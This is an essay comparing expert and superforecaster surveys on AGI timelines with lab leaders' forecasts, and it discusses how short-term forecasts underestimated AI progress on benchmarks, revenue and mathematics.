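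AI Impacts asked experts when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. But when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

These two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply by 2042, they can also do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Sarma and colleagues add that even with a single definition, changing how the question is asked can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A date from a survey like this is therefore a rough indication of opinion, and how it changes over time is probably more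 informative than the date itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, many of whom do not build AI. Of the 277 experts who answered the round reported in *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 came from industry, and the other 157 were economists or research staff at think tanks. LEAP also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

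LEAP asked about AGI directly in its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote describes a stricter standard of quality, which is beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

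The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the medians together gives a chance of roughly

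$$0.8\times0.5=0.4$$

by 2050. The chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the two medians may come from different people. The date also depends on when panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

LEAP asked about agreement among panellists because no outside test will settle the matter, but an earlier survey had shown how answers to such questions can be misinterpreted. That survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of that year. The institute then reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is certain that the slow description will fit best, but expects 30% of the panel to judge otherwise, should answer 70% for that description. The report would have presented this as a 70% chance of slow progress.

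A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out, and also objected that even the slow description came close to AGI. Anyone who expected less had no accurate option. The Forecasting Research Institute then revised both its report and its forum post. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the first problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

LEAP's best evidence of changing opinion is a question it asked in summer 2025 and again in the eighth wave. Panellists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. These changes are small given how quickly AI improved over those nine months, and about three quarters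 of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

| Survey | When | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| LEAP, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
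| LEAP, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews, researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |

The Cybernews date comes from its median respondent, who chose "three to five years". The looser definition probably accounts for much of the difference from LEAP, but Cybernews also surveyed different people, and did so after Astra's release.

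### Whether experts have underestimated progress

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, but many of the same groups also made predictions about the next year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these short-term forecasts with what happened. Todd has some interest in the result, because he is a LEAP panellist and wrote a 2025 article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The table combines his figures with LEAP's.

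| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
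| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time horizon in the table is for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam gives a longer horizon of 4 hours, which would have exceeded the experts' forecast with more than seven months to go.

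Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. LEAP's experts did better in summer 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven or substantially help to do so by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, had predicted such a result in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

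Even before the latest models, experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three tests of mathematics, exam knowledge and reading comprehension, according to an earlier Forecasting Research Institute finding cited in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Some of this record is less damning than it looks, because forecasts with distant dates can so far only have been proved too slow. If an event predicted for 2054 happens in 2026, the mistake is clear at once, but a prediction that was too early can't be proved wrong until 2054 has passed. The forecasts for the end of 2025 could have been proved wrong in either direction, and they were too low as well.

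A different group of forecasters did much better. In a survey at the start of 2025, their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, according to Epoch AI, which describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional worried about AI's dangers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group underestimated revenue, and that its median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. The group's accuracy on the tests is only a modest reason to take that date more seriously, because a person could extend the trend in test scores correctly for a year and still be wrong about whether continual learning will be solved by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats it as an open question how strongly accuracy over a few years correlates with accuracy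 over longer periods.

Experts underestimated what AI systems could do but were about right on how little this would change most people's work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Lab leaders made nearly the opposite mistake. Todd finds them only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. But Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 was at best partly right. LEAP's definition of AGI requires success in every office job, so predicting when AI will meet it is more like predicting AI's effect on work than predicting a test score is.

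### Where experts and lab leaders disagree

The two groups disagree less about whether AGI needs new ideas than most news reports suggest. Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two breakthroughs, and Altman has spoken of medium-sized ones. Both could have agreed with the 52% in the Cybernews survey, and Hassabis could probably have agreed with AAAI's 76% too, since he expects that scaling alone will not be enough.

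They disagree mainly about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. Huang can say that AGI has arrived because his test is a company that might last only a few months, which LEAP's experts would not count. But definitions cannot explain Hassabis's forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he said an AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. That is a higher standard than LEAP's, yet he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, about two decades before LEAP's median expert does.

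Lab leaders have information that others lack. A researcher who used to work at a frontier lab told Field and colleagues that insiders had watched successive arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. This fits the forecasting record, in which leaders predicted the next models better than outside experts did. AI Impacts' respondents probably include too few lab researchers, since the labs now publish less in the places where it looked for names. But the four interviewees who had left frontier labs, including that researcher, disagreed with one another even though they had seen much of the same progress from inside. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but their disagreement suggests that inside experience does not lead everyone to the same view.

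Sceptics prefer incentives as the explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers considered the leaders' forecasts marketing that helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Incentives may well affect what a chief executive says in public, but they are a weaker explanation for the views of the lab researchers in the interviews, who spoke anonymously and had no investors to impress, though some may own shares in their companies. Academics have incentives too. One professor said that academics who do not criticise seem not to know enough, and another participant said that raising these ideas could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

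Selection probably explains more of the difference between lab researchers and academics. Interviewees said that strong believers in AI tend to leave universities for the labs. That would make lab staff more optimistic than academics even if working at a lab changed nobody's mind. Lab researchers also discuss rapid progress with colleagues who mostly share their view, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

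The record is a good reason to expect AI capabilities sooner than the experts forecast, particularly for work that a computer can check. It is a much weaker reason to adopt the leaders' dates for AGI. Labs can test their next models before anyone else, but this inside information helps least with an obstacle like continual learning, because nobody has yet found a method to test.
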